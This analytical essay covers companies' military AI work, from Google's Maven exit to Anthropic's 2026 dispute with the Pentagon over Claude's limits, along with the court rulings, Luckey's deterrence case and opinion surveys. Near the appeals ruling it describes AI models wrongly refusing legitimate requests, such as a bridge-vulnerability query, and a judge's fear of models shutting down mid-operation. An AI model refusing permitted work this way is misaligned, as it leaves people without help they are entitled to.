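Several companies picked up the work Google gave up in 2018. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, Palmer Luckey's weapons company, was already working on Project Maven. Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft took on other parts. Google's image recognition was among the best in the world, so its departure may have delayed the program by some months, but there is no public evidence that it did. As far as outsiders can tell, the military got the same capability from other suppliers.

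In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a big Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. But by December 2022 it was sharing another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. A targeting program in which an officer approved each strike could meet that standard, but the old list would probably have ruled it out.

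Gioino notes that in April 2026 a group of employees urged Google's chief executive to refuse classified military AI work. They seem to have failed, because by October the Pentagon was using Google's models, among others, in place of Anthropic's. The protesters of 2018 had succeeded even though only about 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees signed their petition. But they were asking Google to give up one small contract, whereas by 2026 the company had years of Pentagon business to protect and rivals were eager to take it.

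### OpenAI drops its ban

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools.

That December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on systems that detect and shoot down drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, and the project is a good example of AI that might "defend peace," as Li put it. But a program that steers an interceptor into a drone is part of a weapon, so the project is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the remaining ban. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and the announcement mentioned "warfighting" as well as office work.

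OpenAI's participation changed its own rules much more clearly than it changed the military's. The best evidence that it did influence the military is its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, made as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. OpenAI says this contract has the same safeguards Anthropic had asked for, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). If so, OpenAI got terms by cooperating that Anthropic couldn't get through defiance. But similar promises can have very different exceptions, and outsiders would need both full contracts to compare them.

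### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, never withdrew from national security work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He said Anthropic was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks, where officials used it for intelligence analysis and simulations. Much of that use went through Palantir, which Mathews (2026) calls the main channel between Claude and the Pentagon.

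Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these phrases and much of the timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept that language.

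Anthropic refused on February 26. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), but it stood to lose much more because officials had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk." They had also threatened to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

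He had a point about the logic, but a customer can sensibly worry about a product because it has become essential. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that the State Department, the Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they had done so the following Monday. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

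The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over uses of AI that neither said it wanted. The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-March, two weeks into the war with Iran, it was still using Claude within Anthropic's terms, Axios reported. Those terms may not have prevented any strikes. Both sides cared about who would decide how Claude could be used if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

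The dispute was also partly about wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the department's last offer included "legalese" that would let it ignore the safeguards at will. The department didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. People can also reasonably disagree about what "autonomous" means. Under the Pentagon's directive, a Ukrainian drone that finishes its dive on its own is semi-autonomous, but a cautious supplier might call it autonomous because nobody can stop it once it loses contact with the pilot.

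### What replacing Claude cost

Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

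Both men had reasons to say so. Michael had helped lead the fight with Anthropic, and Palantir had to keep its biggest product running. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which at the time couldn't run AI agents or connect to email, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models.

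The switch took longer than planned. The 180 days ran out on September 2, but the BBC reported only on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it looked for replacements. Amodei had said it was a priority that troops not lose the tools they relied on, and Anthropic didn't withdraw Claude in the middle of the war, which could have left the military without a replacement for seven months.

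Stan reports that the military now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models that anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes startup founders suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. Using several makes the Pentagon more resilient, but it also gives the next company that wants to set limits less leverage, because an officer whose model declines a task can switch to another.

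### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had made it under two laws, and by December it had won one case and lost the other. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's views. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic and had no basis to believe it would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

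*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under Lin's ruling, the department may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes but may not penalize that supplier's dealings with others.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority opinion, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly in a military operation.

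Whether that fear is reasonable depends on how a limit works. A contract clause doesn't stop anything by itself, and if an officer breaks it, the legal dispute comes later. But companies also train their models to decline some requests, and a model can refuse a legitimate one. An analyst who asks for the weak points of a bridge might be refused because her request resembles a terrorist's. This can happen with any company's model, even if the company has agreed to every lawful use, so it is a better argument for testing models thoroughly than for blacklisting one supplier.

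Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Until then, the Pentagon had used such labels for companies tied to foreign adversaries, which might hide something in their products, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract.

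Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

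Anthropic's refusal changed which company supplied the military, and it may change the law, but it had little lasting effect on what the military could do. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Google lost nothing like that in 2018, and an executive considering a refusal today would have to weigh such a loss.

### Luckey's argument from deterrence

Luckey, whom Isaacson cited to Li as the champion of military work, made his fullest case for it in the TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025). He began with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision weapons in eight days. He said China can build ships and missiles far faster than America can, so America can't win by building more of the same. In his view, it needs large numbers of cheap weapons that run mostly on their own, because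 it doesn't have enough people to steer each one and an enemy can jam the radio link to a piloted drone.

He wants these weapons mainly as a deterrent. He argued that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win, and that Putin invaded Ukraine because he thought he could. On this view, China's leaders wouldn't start an invasion if they could see it would fail, and an engineer who avoids weapons work makes war more likely, even if she hates war.

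This is a serious argument, and Ukraine makes it more persuasive than it was in 2018. But it fits AI weapons badly in one respect. An enemy can count aircraft carriers from space, but can't tell how good a drone's software is until the drone fights. If two countries each believe their own secret software is better, they will disagree about who would win, which Luckey says leads to war. Public demonstrations would help, but would also teach the enemy how to beat the weapon.

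Peter Robinson, who interviewed Luckey for the Hoover Institution (2026), raised another objection by quoting Henry Kissinger's warning that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides interact. Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. He said the software that flies a fighter is different, and engineers can make it respond the same way every time.

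That is true of many flight programs, but Kissinger was worried about how two programs would interact. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used simple programs to price new copies of a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each program was perfectly predictable on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every round, and it passed $23 million before anyone noticed. Opposing air forces can't test their programs against each other beforehand, and a mistake in the air would be harder to reverse than a pricing error.

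### The smarter mine

Luckey also argues that refusing military work can be immoral even if nobody is deterred. "I love killer robots," he told the TED audience, and he pointed out that people have set traps for thousands of years. A pit or a mine already kills without anyone choosing the victim. He sees "no moral high ground" in refusing to give a mine the AI it would need to distinguish a school bus from a Russian tank. He wants people to ask whether each use is ethical and who takes responsibility for it, rather than reject the whole technology.

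He is right if the army is going to lay the mine anyway. A mine that spares the bus is better than one that doesn't, and an engineer who could have added the camera would have to justify leaving it out. But the army might also lay no mine, as the members of the Mine Ban Treaty have promised. Armies may also use more weapons because the weapons are better. If the new mine kills civilians by mistake a tenth as often, but the army lays twenty times as many, twice as many civilians will die.

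Luckey says that AI makes attacks more precise and reduces collateral damage. People in the business often cite speed instead. Sankar said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week per planner, that cuts the labor by a factor of 1,000. This could give officers more time to check each target, but the time saved doesn't seem to have been used that way at Minab, where American missiles hit a school.

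### If principled people refuse

At a talk in 2022, Luckey suggested that people who refuse to work on autonomous weapons leave the job to "less principled people," according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022). In his TED talk he made the same argument about countries, saying that if the United States doesn't lead, authoritarian governments that don't share its ethics will.

Gregory Allen made a more modest version of the argument during the Maven dispute. His article *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, appeared in *Nature*. He thought the military would adopt AI as inevitably as it had adopted electricity, and that doing so would carry many ethical and technical risks. The military would need talented researchers to help it stay within ethical lines, so he argued that their withdrawal created a "moral hazard,"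 the economists' term for people taking risks at others' expense. An engineer who withdraws keeps a clear conscience, while the people under the drone bear the harm from a worse system.

Allen's use of "some" allows for refusing particular projects. Later events partly support him. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, drafted by an advisory board led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The principles call for systems to be traceable and reliable, among other things. Industry insiders did influence policy in this case, though the protest at Google had given the Pentagon a good reason to ask for their help. But the principles haven't always been applied in the field, as the congressional audit of October 2026 showed.

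Principled people improve a weapon only if they have some say in how it works or what the military does with it. They can still choose a careful confidence threshold or insist on another round of tests. But Luckey wants them to build weapons and leave the rules of use to the government. When Anthropic tried to put its principles in a contract, he told Axios that he backed the blacklisting and would have reacted more forcefully.

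### Who should set the limits?

Luckey gave Axios a practical reason for this. If every supplier set its own conditions, he said, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork," and planners would have to check each operation against five companies' rules. Those checks could take up time that officers need to prepare urgent operations, such as rescues.

The Pentagon also gave a constitutional reason, that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command," according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Voters can remove a president who misuses an army, but not the head of a software company.

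Amodei answered that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making." Two broad rules are much easier to follow than five long rulebooks, and a company that states its terms before a war isn't commanding anyone in it. The chain-of-command argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has four or five suppliers, since a refusal comes close to a veto only when the military has no other supplier.

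Luckey also conceded that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent" to Anthropic's limits by asking more tactfully, and OpenAI says it got equivalent limits. If so, the Pentagon could accept different limits from different suppliers after all. But negotiating with each company is a poor way to set rules on autonomous weapons, because the outcome depended on which executives got along. Congress could settle both of Anthropic's questions by law, which would put every supplier under the same limits.

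### Can a supplier control what happens later?

Objectors have a practical argument too. As the Future of Life Institute put it in 2018, a company can't ensure that software it writes for a harmless military purpose won't later help to kill people. The academics who wrote to Li and other Google executives that May concluded that Google should not develop military technologies at all.

Maven is good evidence for them. Google described its image recognition as "for non-offensive uses only," and within eight years the program helped officers strike thousands of targets in Iran. Google's code may no longer be in Maven, but the company's promise about its own software did not limit what the program became.

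Microsoft's experience shows how hard it is to monitor a customer. Its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but in August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, which learned of the problem from journalists, investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September. The unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then, and Microsoft couldn't stop the surveillance by withdrawing its services. A supplier would usually see even less of what a customer does on a classified network.

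However, the objectors' argument also applies to civilian software, because nobody can control its later use either. Nvidia publishes Nemotron for anyone to download, and the Pentagon uses it. Li published ImageNet for researchers, and the methods that won its contest now help drones find trucks. If a supplier is to blame for every use it can't control, engineers would have to stop publishing almost everything.

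A better version of the argument considers how much the supplier adds. The Pentagon could have used Google's free software without Google's help, but it needed the company's agreement to send Google engineers to an air base to adapt it. An engineer who has published code can consistently refuse to do that kind of adaptation, because it requires an engineer like her, even though another may well agree to do it.

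Refusal has occasionally changed the terms of military work. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha. They called off the boycott within days, after the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Unlike Google's employees, the researchers couldn't easily be replaced, because a university needs foreign colleagues to visit and work with it, and these had all refused together. But they succeeded at only one laboratory, and Hanwha could still do the work elsewhere.

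### What researchers and the public say

Sankar blames much of the fear of AI on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement he called a "doomsday cult." He said most American AI researchers share the movement's outlook. Surveys suggest that unease about AI weapons is much too widespread for effective altruism to explain it.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question was about AI in general, and people might answer differently about weapons if they had just heard Luckey describe the fall of Taiwan. But the result shows that most people don't put the race with other countries above everything else.

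In an older poll, from the end of 2020, Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries about weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one percent opposed their use in war, 21 percent supported it, and the rest weren't sure. Two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners for a ban paid for the poll. It came before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so opposition may be softer now.

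The wording of a poll also affects its results. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. Luckey's argument evidently persuades people, so a poll that leaves it out will find more opposition than one that includes it.

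AI researchers distinguish sharply between kinds of military work. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences whether they supported or opposed other researchers working on three military applications.

| Application | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% |
| Surveillance | 20% |
| Logistics | 6% |

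Only about one in six of the invited researchers took part, and those who care most about ethics may have been more likely to respond. This could have inflated all three figures, but it doesn't easily explain why the first is nearly ten times the last.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in 2019 and found that about three-quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Respondents thought the best reason to accept was the chance to work on interesting problems with unusual resources, and the best reason to refuse was discomfort with how the military would use the results. A RAND study published in 2022 found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, but software engineers at large technology companies were less comfortable with AI that helps to kill than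 those at defense contractors were.

These surveys of professionals are six or seven years old, from before ChatGPT and before most of these companies had large military contracts, so they provide a baseline but don't measure opinion in 2026. They suggest that the protesters at Google and the enthusiasts at Anduril were both unrepresentative, and that most people in the field accepted some military work but opposed machines that kill on their own.

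Li's answer to Isaacson fits in that middle, because she accepted some military AI and asked for some control over it. Even Luckey says he wants to judge each use separately, so her method is closer to his than Isaacson implied in his question. But Li named no use that she would accept or refuse, whereas Luckey discusses mines and fighter jets, Amodei named two uses he wouldn't allow, and the researchers in Zhang's survey gave different answers for weapons and logistics.
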